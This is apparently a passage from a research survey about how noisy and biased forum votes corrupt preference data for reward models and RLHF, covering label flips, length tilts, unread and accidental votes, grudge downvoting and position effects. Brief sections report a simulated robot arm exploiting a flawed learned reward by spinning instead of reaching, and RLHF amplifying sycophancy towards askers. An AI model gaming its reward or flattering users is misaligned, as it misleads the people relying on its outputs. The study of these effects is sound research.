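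Random swaps also made the smaller model rely more on length. The correlation between a reply's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped, even though the swaps were unrelated to length. With less useful information in the labels, the model seems to have relied more on a feature that was easy to learn. Random errors in the data can therefore still produce a systematic preference in the model.

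Random label errors also make chatbots trained on the pairs worse. Luo and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They randomly flipped labels in a set of about 20,000 comparisons, then used a reward model to compare the resulting models with one trained on the original labels. The win rate, where 50% means equally good, was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

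Researchers saw this mismatch between accuracy and behaviour in simulated robots before it became a common worry about chatbots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on pairs of robot movements, using preferences generated from a known true reward, and then trained robots to maximise the learned reward. When they added noise to the preferences, for instance by flipping 10% of the labels, test accuracy stayed high but the robots did much worse at their tasks. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced robots that performed worse than those trained with 98.5% models.

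The test pairs resemble the training pairs, but a robot trained to maximize reward soon finds movements unlike anything in the data, where a small flaw in the reward model can have a large effect. One robot arm learned to spin very fast instead of reaching for its target, because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training examples. This happened even with noise-free preferences, so noise made an existing problem worse.

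Tien and colleagues simulated a user who chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which put just under 3% of labels at odds with the true reward. Increasing the number of these noisy pairs from 7,140 to 52,326 appeared to make the simulated robots perform worse. The networks controlling them were small, so the result may not carry over to language models. Still, the guarantee that random flips preserve the order applies to the kind of pairs in the data, and optimisation tends to produce behaviour unlike that in those pairs.

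### What a tilt does to a pair

Systematic error is worse in a different way. Suppose voters give long replies a bonus $b$, whatever they contain. A short reply A with a true lead of $d$ over a long reply B then appears to lead by only $d-b$, and the observed preference becomes

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\sigma(d-b)$$

For a true preference of 0.8, $d$ is about 1.39. A bonus of 0.5 lowers the observed preference to 0.71, so the label still usually favours A. A bonus of 2 lowers it to 0.35, so most labels favour the wrong reply, as happens whenever $b$ exceeds $d$. Even a bonus of 0.5 reverses every pair in which a majority of readers, but fewer than about 62%, truly prefer the short reply. Collecting more data gives a more precise estimate of $d-b$ but does not reduce $b$.

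Systematic error can reverse the observed preference with fewer wrong labels than random error needs. If 55% of readers prefer the short reply and 10% of labels flip at random, the observed preference for the short reply is 54%, so it stays ahead. If 10% of labels instead go to the long reply whatever the reader prefers, only 5.5% of all labels are wrong, because some of those readers preferred the long reply anyway. But the observed preference for the short reply drops to 49.5%, which puts the long reply ahead.

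Systematic error may be impossible to detect from the labels alone. Luo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the wrong labels are exactly those on pairs that the true ranking rule and some other rule order differently. The labels then fit the other rule perfectly, so a model trained on them learns the wrong rule even though most of the labels are right.

In less extreme simulations, Luo and colleagues measured the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, where zero means the two rank replies identically. Averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%, ordinary DPO was off by about 22 degrees when flips were random and 34 degrees when they depended on an irrelevant feature. With correct labels, the angle was about 9 degrees in both set-ups. Random flips probably widened the angle by making the estimate less precise, which more data would improve, whereas the additional error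 from the irrelevant feature is a bias.

A model also learns the direction of a bias in its training data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, 2026) derives this for annotators who favour answers that agree with the person asking. If annotators lean towards agreement on a given prompt, an idealised reward model learns to reward agreement on that prompt, and a lean the other way has the opposite effect. The bias can survive even when the dataset covers both sides of a debate, because annotators can favour answers that flatter whichever side the prompt takes.

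Trained models also show strong tilts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models favoured structured replies 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time. The features studied had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The study traced these tilts to imbalances between preferred and rejected replies in the training data. So a model can exaggerate a pattern in its labels, and a tilt in forum votes could become larger in the reward model.

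### Why more voters help only with some mistakes

Suppose voters compare two replies directly and the majority decides the label. In one case, each voter picks the better reply with probability 0.68, as in the example with random flips. In another, a shared tilt has lowered the probability to 0.45. If the voters decide independently, the chance that the majority is right is:

| Number of voters | Each right with probability 0.68 | Each right with probability 0.45 |
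|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 45% |
| 11 | 90% | 37% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Random mistakes cancel because voters err in different directions. A shared bias pushes voters the same way, so a large crowd is more consistently wrong than a small one. This is a problem for forum data because a dataset builder would naturally trust a pair with thousands of votes.

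Voters can also make mistakes together without leaning any particular way on average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, separate this from a tilt. They consider paid raters under prolonged stress, who might come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction $f$ of labels come from stressed raters, and stress changes the probability of preferring a reply by $\delta$, the average preference moves from $p_0$ to

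$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta$$

This shift is present whether or not the raters influence one another. Correlation between raters separately reduces the information in their labels. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels contain only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Hiring more raters in separate groups would restore the lost precision but would not change $f\delta$.

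Training a chatbot on the reward can magnify a small shift in the labels. If 20% of labels come from stressed raters and stress moves their preference by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the reward gap grows from zero to 0.12. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and in the ideal case a reward shift of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=0.1$, a shift of 0.12 multiplies those odds by about 3.3.

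All of these results are derived mathematically. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk took no measurements from preference raters, and they say the values of $f$, $\delta$ and the correlation are illustrative. Their evidence of stress comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, which are different jobs from preference rating. Their planned pilot would test whether their measures of emotional language work, not whether stress changed anyone's choices. The algebra also applies to forum voters who share a habit, but $f$ and $\delta$ have to come from studies of actual voting.

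### An experiment that seems to show the opposite

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, found that random corruption did far more harm than what they call systematic shift. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (the first reply is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), with 0 for a tie. They corrupted a share of the labels and tested the models on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models:

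| Share of labels corrupted | Score with "systematic shift" | Score with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

The result conflicts with the tilt argument only in wording. In this experiment, a "shift" moved a label one level up or down with equal chance, so the shifts had no overall direction. A label of +2 became +1 or +3, which still favored the first reply, and a label of +1 became +2 or a tie. No shift could reverse a preference. In the terms used here, the shifts were small random errors in the strength of a preference.

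The random corruption was much harsher, so it's not surprising that it hurt more. It replaced a label with any of the seven levels, each equally likely. A label of +2 therefore had three chances in seven of becoming negative, which reverses the preference, and one in seven of becoming a tie.

Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that their method handled the shifts because it learns the boundaries between levels, such as how large a reward gap counts as "significantly better". Learning these boundaries could help with raters who exaggerate every preference, but it would not remove a bonus for long replies, because the boundaries are the same for all pairs and the bonus applies only when one reply is longer. Testing the tilt argument would require moving labels towards one kind of reply and checking whether the model starts to favour it.

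### Sources of vote error by kind

Few sources of error in forum votes are purely random or purely systematic, so the table classifies each by its main effect on preference pairs. The last column assumes the new voters behave like the old ones, except where noted.

| Source | Kind | Replies it favours | Effect of more voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in who happened to vote | Random | Neither | Cancels out |
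| Accidental clicks | Mostly random | Neither, if slips go both ways equally | Cancels out |
| Votes on unread replies | Random if blind, systematic if voters go by length, format or author | Those that look good at a glance | Removes only the blind part |
| Downvoting rival answers | Systematic | The downvoter's own | Dilutes it if the newcomers lack the habit |
| Position and timing | Systematic | Early replies and those near the top | None, as newcomers see the same page order |
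| Herding | Systematic, though the first votes may be luck | Those that got ahead first | Can entrench the early lead |
| Brigades, vote rings, bought votes and bots | Systematic | Whichever the organisers choose | Dilutes it unless the organised votes grow too |
| Blurring of displayed scores | Random | Neither | Matters less as the gap in scores widens |
| Taste for jokes or agreeable opinions | Real disagreement about what makes a good reply | Those that suit the community | Measures the community's taste more precisely |

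## Careless votes: unread posts, accidental clicks and habitual downvoting

Some voters haven't read the post, some click the wrong button, and some downvote out of habit or because they hold a grudge. Researchers have good data on votes cast without reading, scattered data on habitual downvoting, and almost none on accidental clicks.

### Voting without reading

Vote totals don't show whether voters read the post, so Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, tracked what people did on Reddit. They recruited 309 registered users to install a browser extension, which logged about 1.8 million interactions with the site, including clicks, page loads and votes, from August 2015 to July 2016.

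Participants voted on 41,540 posts, and for 30,421 of them (73%) they had opened neither the content nor the comments before voting. 31% of participants opened either one before fewer than a fifth of their votes, and 17% did so before at least four-fifths. Frequent voters were no more likely to skip the reading than infrequent ones.

The participants volunteered, and Glenski and colleagues don't treat them as representative of Reddit. The extension also didn't record anything people read in another app, on another device or while signed out. Someone who had already read an article on a newspaper's site would count as not having opened it, so the 73% is probably somewhat too high as a measure of uninformed voting.

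The 73% figure also describes posts, while preference pairs are made of replies. A Reddit post usually appears in a list as a headline with voting arrows beside it, so a reader can vote without seeing the rest. A comment normally appears with its text next to the arrows. Participants cast about 4.6 times as many votes on comments as on posts, so the figure covers the smaller part of their voting. People can still vote on a long comment after reading only its first line, but this would not show up in a click log. Votes based on headlines affect preference data mainly by influencing which questions are included, since SHP was built from each subreddit's top-scoring posts.

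As a worst case, suppose 73% of votes on replies were also cast without reading. Replies A and B each get 100 votes, and people who read them upvote A 90% of the time and B 80% of the time. If everyone reads, A's score (upvotes minus downvotes) is 20 points higher on average, and chance puts B ahead only about 2% of the time. If 73% vote without reading and upvote either reply 85% of the time, A's average lead shrinks to 5.4 points and B leads about 26% of the time. More voters would fix this because those who don't read favour neither reply, but more voters wouldn't help if non-readers judged replies by appearance. If B is longer, and non-readers upvote it 90% of the time and A only 80%, B finishes about 9 points ahead on average.

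In the logs, participants were also about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. However, when Glenski and Weninger analysed 186 of the same users in *Predicting User-Interactions on Reddit* (2017), they found only a small effect of rank on the front page and a clearer one within individual subreddits.

Glenski and colleagues also looked for fatigue. They split the logs into sessions wherever a user was inactive for more than an hour, and measured how much a post's score rose after a participant upvoted it, relative to the typical score in that subreddit. Among people whose sessions mostly lasted more than 53 minutes, posts they upvoted late in a session rose less than those upvoted early. People with shorter sessions showed no significant decline.

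This is weak evidence that tired people vote carelessly. The decline differed significantly from a baseline that shuffled the events, but not from one that shuffled the pauses between them. The measure also scores votes higher when later voters agree with them, so an upvote for a good post that nobody else noticed counts as a poor vote. Glenski and colleagues found no link between fatigue and voting without reading.

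### Votes cast by mistake

Some votes are accidental. In *Forums meta question*, on a forum for phone software, prophanetes described downvoting a post while scrolling past it. Another member had done the same several times and now scrolls with the other thumb. In *“Like” sensitivity on meta*, members of a different forum complain that they discover accidental likes only after the time limit for removing them has passed. An accidental like can only raise a post's score, so the direction of these errors depends partly on which buttons a site has.

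No forum seems to have a published rate of mistaken votes. Advertisers can estimate their rate of accidental clicks. *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (2023) labels a click accidental if the person returns from the advertiser's page within a few seconds. Voting doesn't take anyone to another page, so this test can't be used on votes. Withdrawn votes, which the Notre Dame extension logged, would be a rough substitute, because people also withdraw votes when they change their minds.

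The closest thing to a count of accidental clicks comes from Stack Exchange, which found that a timing fault had let members vote more than once on the same post since the network's first day. Stack Overflow had about 13,000 duplicate votes, or one for every few thousand of its tens of millions of posts, and Mathematics had about 3,000. Nearly all appeared to be accidental. The company deleted them and now removes new ones daily. These voters had chosen the direction they wanted, however, so the count doesn't measure how often people click the wrong arrow.

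Stack Exchange also makes accidental votes hard to correct. Members have five minutes to change a vote, after which it is locked unless someone edits the post. The lock is meant to stop members from downvoting rival answers, posting their own, and withdrawing the downvotes once their answer has risen. A contributor to *Why is there a need to lock votes* argues that without the lock, such tactics and the spiteful removal of old upvotes would be much more common than honest corrections.

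Nobody has measured how often people hit the wrong arrow, but the rarity of downvotes limits how high that rate can be. If the mistake is equally common in both directions, the error rate can't exceed the share of votes that are downvotes. Downvotes made up 8% of the votes on posts that Glenski and Weninger analysed. *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (Candellone, Babul and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were only 3% of all votes on Menéame, a Spanish news site that works much like Reddit. The error rate on Menéame therefore can't be much above 3%, and is probably far lower, since most of its downvotes are deliberate. The rate could differ on other sites and in phone apps.

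The table shows how often slips at various rates would reverse the order of a pair of replies. It assumes that every voter meant to upvote, that slips are independent, and that each reply starts with one automatic point.

| Intended scores | 0.1% of votes reversed | 1% reversed | 3% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| 12 and 4 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
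| 300 and 280 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 300 and 299 | 20% | 42% | 45% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks, because a one-point lead among 300 voters was never good evidence that the first reply was better. In the other rows, even a 3% error rate does little damage. A builder who drops near-ties would remove most of the damage.

Accidental taps by readers who didn't intend to vote can make up a sizable share of recorded votes, because readers far outnumber voters. If 1 reader in 100 votes deliberately and 1 in 1,000 taps an arrow by accident, about 9% of recorded votes are accidents. Each accident moves the score by only one point, but accidents increase with the number of readers, so widely read replies would lose the most points to accidental downvotes.

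### Downvoting by habit or grudge

Among Reddit members who had made their voting histories public, the most active 10% cast 86% of the votes (*Cura*, 2023). Downvotes were 26% of the total, about three times their share among the Notre Dame participants. Neither downvote share is a safe estimate for Reddit as a whole, because the two groups volunteered for different things and the Notre Dame figure covers only posts. The 86% figure combines upvotes and downvotes, so it doesn't show that downvoting is equally concentrated.

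Most downvoters give respectable reasons. In autumn 2020 Stack Overflow showed a survey to a random 10% of the people who clicked the downvote arrow, and received 1,455 responses. Respondents could choose more than one reason, and about 47% said the post lacked research or effort, 43% said it was unclear or not useful, and 30% chose "Other". The list did not include grudges or mistakes, and one member commented that few people would admit to voting against the author. Only 56.5% of respondents had enough reputation for their downvotes to count, so many of the answers came from people whose downvotes did not affect scores.

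Voting patterns are clearer in studies that identify both the voter and the recipient. Candellone and colleagues collected 3.1 million votes on Menéame comments from December 2022 to August 2023. The site's guidelines reserve negative votes for spam and rule-breaking, but members mostly use them to express disapproval. The members who used negative votes most were at the political extremes, and far-left members downvoted far-right members more than vice versa.

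Part of that pattern comes from the method, which places people further apart when they downvote each other, so heavy downvoters tend to look extreme. But the pattern also has some independent support. In discussions of the war in Ukraine, the members the method placed at the pro-Russian extreme also upvoted stories from the Russian state outlet RT.

Candellone and colleagues also examined pairs of members who had each voted on the other's comments at least three times. On Spanish politics, 92% of these pairs upvoted each other almost every time, and just under 2% downvoted each other almost every time. On Ukraine, mutual downvoters made up nearly 4% of pairs. When one member of a pair downvoted the other almost every time, the other did the same in 77% of cases on politics and 96% on Ukraine. This doesn't prove retaliation, because two people with opposite views would produce the same pattern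 even without a grudge.

Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, come closer to testing retaliation, using about 140 million votes on 42 million comments from four news sites, including CNN and Breitbart. People whose comment received an unusually low share of upvotes for that site downvoted others more in the week after than in the week before. Those who received an unusually high share didn't significantly change how much they downvoted.

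The retaliation doesn't seem to have a fixed target. Cheng and colleagues found that the people voting on a given author changed drastically from one comment to the next, which suggests that members rarely have enemies who follow them from comment to comment. *Excess reciprocity distorts reputation in online social networks* (2016) found signs of tit-for-tat hostility on the technology site Slashdot, where users could label each other friend or foe, but none in its Wikipedia data. Foe labels are aimed at a person, so they are a poor guide to votes on posts.

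Some users do repeatedly downvote one person out of spite. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021) quotes a member who was hit by four bursts of downvotes, two of them large and two small enough to go unnoticed. In two of these bursts, apparently the small ones, the downvoter picked three or four of the member's top-rated questions. The member loses reputation, but their posts' standing relative to others hardly changes because the targeted posts already have high scores.

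Downvotes don't usually drive people away. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) followed 76,800 authors who had posted in the debate subreddit ChangeMyView. After three downvoted comments in a row, they were slightly more likely to stay in the same community than after three upvoted ones. Cheng and colleagues found that poorly rated authors later posted more often and that the text of their comments got worse.

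Commenters who had been rated poorly also received lower scores on their later comments than the text seemed to deserve. On CNN, when they commented again in the same thread, their share of upvotes was 48 percentage points below what a model predicted from the words alone. The model was a weak predictor, so some of that gap may reflect differences in quality that it missed. But if any of it reflects hostility to the author, preference pairs that include those comments are systematically biased against that author.

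### What one downvote does to a pair

One downvote removes a third of the points from a reply with a score of 3, but only a third of one percent from a reply with a score of 300. If the reply with 3 points is paired with one that has 2, that downvote creates a tie and the pair drops out of the data. A second downvote reverses the pair. If the reply with 300 points is paired with one that has 200, it would take 101 downvotes to reverse the pair.

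The downvote also affects where Reddit displays the reply. Under the published "best" formula, a comment with three upvotes and no downvotes has a ranking value of 0.65. One downvote lowers it to 0.43, below the 0.55 of a comment with two upvotes and no downvotes. For a comment with 300 upvotes, one downvote lowers the value only from 0.995 to 0.989. An early downvote can therefore reduce the number of people who read a reply, and the lower score may influence those who do.

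Someone who downvotes every reply in a thread does less harm than one might expect, because every score falls by the same amount:

| Scores before | Scores after | Difference | Score ratio before | Score ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 12 and 4 | 11 and 3 | 8 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| 300 and 200 | 299 and 199 | 100 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The order stays the same, but the score ratio rises when scores are low, so the preference looks stronger than it was. A dataset builder who requires a ratio of at least 2 would reject the first pair before the downvotes and accept it afterwards. SHP, however, would exclude the pair after the downvotes, because a comment needs at least 2 points to qualify. Under Anthropic's rounding of Stack Exchange votes, answers with 5 and 4 net upvotes form a pair, but answers with 4 and 3 tie.

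Even indiscriminate downvoters can only vote on replies that exist when they visit. Suppose two equally good replies would both have scored 5, but a habitual downvoter visits before the second is posted and downvotes the first. The first then scores 4 and the second 5, so the later-reply rule keeps the pair even though neither reply is better.

Downvoting only rivals does change the order. Suppose Eva, Finn and Gita answer a question, and other readers' votes give them 5, 6 and 5 points. Eva downvotes both rivals, so the scores become 5, 5 and 4. Eva now ties with Finn instead of trailing him, and beats Gita instead of tying with her.

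If Finn then downvotes Eva and Gita, the scores are 4 for Eva, 5 for Finn and 3 for Gita. Finn has recovered his one-point lead over Eva, but Gita, who downvoted nobody, is still a point behind Eva. With any number of answers, each person who downvotes all their rivals receives one fewer of these downvotes than each person who doesn't. The advantage disappears only if everyone who answers does it.

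## Position and timing: votes depend on who saw the reply

A reply can only collect votes from people who see it. In the earlier example thread, reply A was posted first and ended with a score of 40, while reply C was posted five hours later and ended with 15. If 2,000 people saw A and 300 saw C, then 2% of A's viewers voted for it, compared with 5% of C's, so readers liked C better despite its lower score.

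### Votes as exposure times approval

If $N$ people see a reply, and $a$ is the chance that a viewer upvotes it minus the chance that they downvote it, the expected score is

$$S=N\times a$$

Reddit's automatic point comes on top, but it is too small to matter here. The score ratio between A and C is then a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{S_A}{S_C}=\frac{N_A}{N_C}\times\frac{a_A}{a_C}=6.67\times 0.4=2.67$$

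A developer wants the reward model to learn from the 0.4, but the label depends on the 2.67. If the developer keeps only pairs with a score ratio of at least 2 to avoid doubtful labels, this pair will still be included.

Glenski and Weninger pointed out that a more visible post may also attract downvotes and sink again. When $a$ is negative, each extra viewer lowers the expected score.

### How an early lead grows

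Suppose the first answer to a Stack Exchange question is the only one on the page for 100 readers, and 5% of them upvote it. It has 5 votes when a second answer appears below it. Every later reader reads the first answer, but only half also read the second, and 8% of those upvote it. After another 1,000 readers, the first answer has gained 50 votes and the second 40. The second answer is falling further behind, although people who read it like it better. It would catch up only if more than 10% of its readers upvoted it, which is more than twice the first answer's rate.

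Reddit's "best" order weakens this loop because it ranks comments by estimated approval rather than by vote total. Under the published formula, a new comment with nine upvotes, including the automatic one, and no downvotes ranks above a comment with 45 upvotes and 5 downvotes. But the other eight upvotes have to come from readers who scroll down far enough to find the new comment.

In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how comments and rank affect each other on r/popular, Reddit's site-wide list of trending posts. They recorded the top 100 every two minutes for 11 months in 2022 and 2023, then compared similar posts from a sample of 10,000. Posts with more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up by the next recording, and 12% lower odds of moving down. Moving up at least one place raised the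 rate of new comments by about 8%, and moving up five or more raised it by about 10%.

This evidence is about comments on posts, not votes on replies. Chan and colleagues also couldn't assign ranks at random, so the posts they matched may have differed in ways they didn't measure. Still, the result shows that activity and rank raise each other on Reddit itself.

### How much position matters

Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, isolated the effect of position by hiding the vote counts. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to recommend science stories from a list of 100. Each participant saw the list in one of five orders: random, fixed, the fixed order reversed, most recommended first, or most recently recommended first. The analysis covered 1,518 people.

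The random order gave a fair measure of each story's appeal, because no story had a fixed place in the list. Appeal varied about fourfold between stories. Position mattered at least as much, since a story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down.

When the most recommended stories came first, the order almost stopped changing after about 50 people. Lerman and Hogg ran this version twice with different participants. Among the most appealing quarter of stories, votes in the two runs had no statistically significant correlation. Putting the most recently recommended story first produced votes that matched appeal more closely and were easier to repeat.

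The factor of five may not apply to forums. The list was much longer than most sets of replies, and a message asked participants to make at least five recommendations if they tried to finish with fewer.

Starting position also makes a large difference on real sites. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, recorded the rankings on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology news site, every ten minutes for about two weeks. An article enters the main Hacker News ranking once it passes a minimum score, and where it lands depends partly on what else is there at that moment. Among articles that entered with exactly 3 upvotes within half an hour of submission, those that landed on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

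Stoddard also estimated how many votes each article would have received if the same number of people had seen each one. The model multiplies a position effect by a quality effect, with adjustments for the article's age and, in most cases, its displayed score. Estimated quality had a rank correlation of 0.54 to 0.80 with final scores, depending on the site and subreddit. Mediocre articles rarely became the most popular.

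That is more encouraging than the laboratory result, but it leaves out articles that hardly anyone noticed. Only 1,500 of the roughly 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News in that period reached the main ranking. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a survey of research on the site, cites a finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Another user often submits a good link again, which usually doesn't happen with a good reply.

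Answers to a single question match preference pairs more closely. *The myopia of crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2017) analysed five years of votes in 250 Stack Exchange communities. An answer's position on the page and its share of the page's words were among the strongest predictors of which answer people voted for, and both mattered more as the number of answers grew. Word count itself had a slightly negative association with votes, so voters may have favoured answers that filled more of the screen rather than long answers as such.

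Stack Exchange sorts answers by score, so good answers tend to be near the top, and a correlation between position and votes can't show whether position or quality attracts the votes. A software change in August 2009 made it possible to separate the two effects. Until then, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and afterward it listed them in random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, compared about 200,000 Stack Overflow votes from before the change with 2.8 million from after it.

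When two answers had the same score, the older one was up to 30% more likely to get the next vote if it was always listed first than if the order was random. With 15 answers on the page, its chance was about 45% when listed first and 35% in random order. A random order puts it first half the time, so its chance when listed second must have been about 25%. Moving up one place therefore nearly doubled its chance of getting the vote.

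*Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (Ye, Grogan and colleagues, 2024) studied timing on a larger scale, using 3.16 million Reddit comments on 96,123 posts about mental health. GPT-4 rated each comment for qualities such as relevance, clarity and empathy. Comments from the first half hour got lower ratings than those from the next half hour, but the earliest comments under a post took the largest share of its upvotes.

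Early comments get some of their advantage from being available for longer. To estimate how much, Ye and colleagues simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and chose at random among the comments already there. Early comments did well in the simulation, but not as well as in the real data. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to ranking. The assumption of steady arrivals could also explain some of it, because early comments have a bigger advantage when most readers arrive early, even without ranking.

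### The later-reply rule as an inference

The later-reply rule tries to get around exposure without measuring it. If C leads A despite arriving later, the makers of SHP at Stanford argue, greater visibility can't be the reason. In symbols:

$$\text{if } S_C>S_A>0 \text{ and } N_C\le N_A,\quad\text{then}\quad \frac{S_C}{N_C}>\frac{S_A}{N_A}$$

C received more votes from the same number of viewers or fewer, so its approval rate must be higher. We can apply the rule without knowing the size of either audience, as long as we know which was larger.

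The inference that viewers prefer a later answer with a higher score holds only when scores are positive. Suppose 1,000 people see an early answer and leave it at −5, while 100 people see a later one and leave it at −2. The later answer has the higher score, but it received four times as many net downvotes per viewer. SHP's minimum score avoids this problem, but the inference fails for SHP-2's Stack Exchange pairs when both answers are below zero.

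The tied answers on Stack Overflow offer some support for the rule. When a page had 15 answers and ties were shown in random order, the newer of the tied answers got the next vote about 65% of the time. The newer answer had reached the same score in less time, which is the kind of evidence the rule relies on. But when a page had only two or three answers, voters preferred the older one.

A calculation shows how much depends on the size of the audiences. Suppose 4% of viewers upvote the better reply and 2% upvote the worse one, the later reply is the better one half the time, and votes vary by chance:

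| | 500 people see the earlier reply, 300 the later | 300 people see the earlier reply, 500 the later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels from raw scores, ignoring ties | 84% | 84% |
| Pairs the later-reply rule keeps | 31% | 65% |
| Correct labels among those pairs | over 99% | 77% |

The rule removes nearly all the errors when the earlier reply has the larger audience. When the later reply has the larger audience, the rule does worse than raw scores and keeps twice as many pairs as in the first case. If one thread in five were of this second kind, those threads would supply about a third of the dataset, and 92% of the dataset's labels would be correct.

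### How a later reply can have the larger audience

A thread can draw its largest audience late. Chan and colleagues recorded a median post age of about nine hours on r/popular, so many readers may have arrived long after the first replies. Those readers can see both earlier and later replies, so a later reply gains an advantage only if it ranks higher when they arrive.

Suppose A has 10 upvotes from 200 readers when C gets a quick run of votes and moves above it. Then 5,000 people arrive from r/popular, and 4,000 of them read C while 1,000 read A. If 5% of each reply's readers upvote it, A ends with about 60 points and C with more than 200. The rule keeps the pair and marks C as better, although readers liked the two equally.

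Sorting by newest can also reverse the usual advantage of early replies. Reddit and Stack Exchange both let readers put the latest replies at the top, and the public records don't show which order a voter used.

*Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that later comments tended to score higher in the subreddits AskReddit, science, 4chan and news, while earlier ones did better in the other communities studied. Scores alone can't show whether the later comments in those four were better or had more viewers. None of the four is in SHP, but anyone extending the rule to new subreddits would need to check for this pattern first.

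Even audiences of the same size may consist of different people. A thread's early readers may be regular members of the subreddit, while later readers may be visitors from r/popular. If the visitors upvote more freely, C can overtake A even if neither group considers it better. The formula treats $a$ as a property of the reply, but $a$ also depends on who is reading.

A late reply can also borrow from an early one. Someone might copy A's explanation, fix a mistake in it and collect more votes. The label is then correct, because the new version is better, but the score doesn't show how much credit A deserves. Or C might mostly rebut A, in which case a reward model given only the question and C lacks the context that readers of the thread have. On Stack Exchange, later answers don't seem to improve on earlier ones as a strong general pattern. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues reasoned that such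 improvement would make voters favour newer answers, but posting order had only a weak association with votes.

### What the rule costs

The rule discards every pair in which the earlier reply won, including those it won on merit. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to short stories from the subreddit WritingPrompts. Its training set has 43,827 pairs, 89% fewer than the 395,000 in a version filtered only by minimum votes and size of lead. The rule accounts for only part of that reduction, because the dataset also limited story length and balanced the lengths of winners and losers.

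The surviving pairs are also unusual. If A has five times as many viewers as C, C needs more than five times A's approval rate to win, apart from luck. The dataset therefore contains exceptional late replies but lacks many that were only slightly better than an earlier one, and a reward model would need those close comparisons to learn fine distinctions.

Less obviously, the rule always makes the later reply the preferred one, so the labels can appear to reward anything typical of late replies. Suppose 30% of late replies and 5% of early ones contain a phrase such as "as others have said", which has no effect on votes. In pairs where only one reply contains the phrase, that reply will be the preferred one 89% of the time. A reward model that fits those labels would give the phrase a bonus of about 2.1, more than enough to reverse a true preference of 80 to 20. The rule removes the advantage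 of early replies from the labels but can introduce a bias towards wording typical of late ones.

Length could cause the same problem, because a writer who takes more time may write more. In LitBench, the preferred story was the longer one in 65% of pairs after Fein and colleagues applied the rule. Readers may also have preferred longer stories, so timing may not explain the whole imbalance.

### Comparing replies of about the same age

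A time window limits comparisons to replies posted close together, on the assumption that they had roughly equal exposure. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017) compared Reddit posts made in quick succession rather than dividing each post's score by the average for posts around the same hour, which would unfairly penalise a post that shared its hour with a hit. For replies, Gao and colleagues allowed a gap of up to one hour.

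A window lets either reply win, so the preferred reply isn't always the later one, as it is under the later-reply rule. But the advantage of an hour's head start depends on how quickly the flow of readers falls. If the flow halves every $h$ minutes, a reply posted $g$ minutes before another is available to $2^{g/h}$ times as many people. In the example thread, C's 300 viewers and A's 2,000 would imply a flow that halves about every 110 minutes, so an hour's head start gives a reply 46% more potential readers. If the flow halves every 30 minutes, the same head start gives it four times as many potential readers.

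The window is therefore least reliable at the start of a busy thread, when the page order is also still forming. Ye and colleagues found the lowest-rated comments in this period. A comment from the first half hour and one from the second still fit inside the window as a pair, and the difference in exposure may well favour the worse comment. A shorter window would reduce the problem but leave fewer pairs, and even two replies posted a minute apart can end up at opposite ends of the page.

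### Dividing votes by exposure

The most direct correction is inverse-propensity weighting, which divides a reply's votes by its propensity, the estimated chance that a visitor to the page saw it. If every visitor saw A and 15% saw C, each vote for C counts as $1/0.15$, or about 6.7 votes. C's 15 votes become 100, and A's total stays at 40. The method can use every pair, whichever reply came first.

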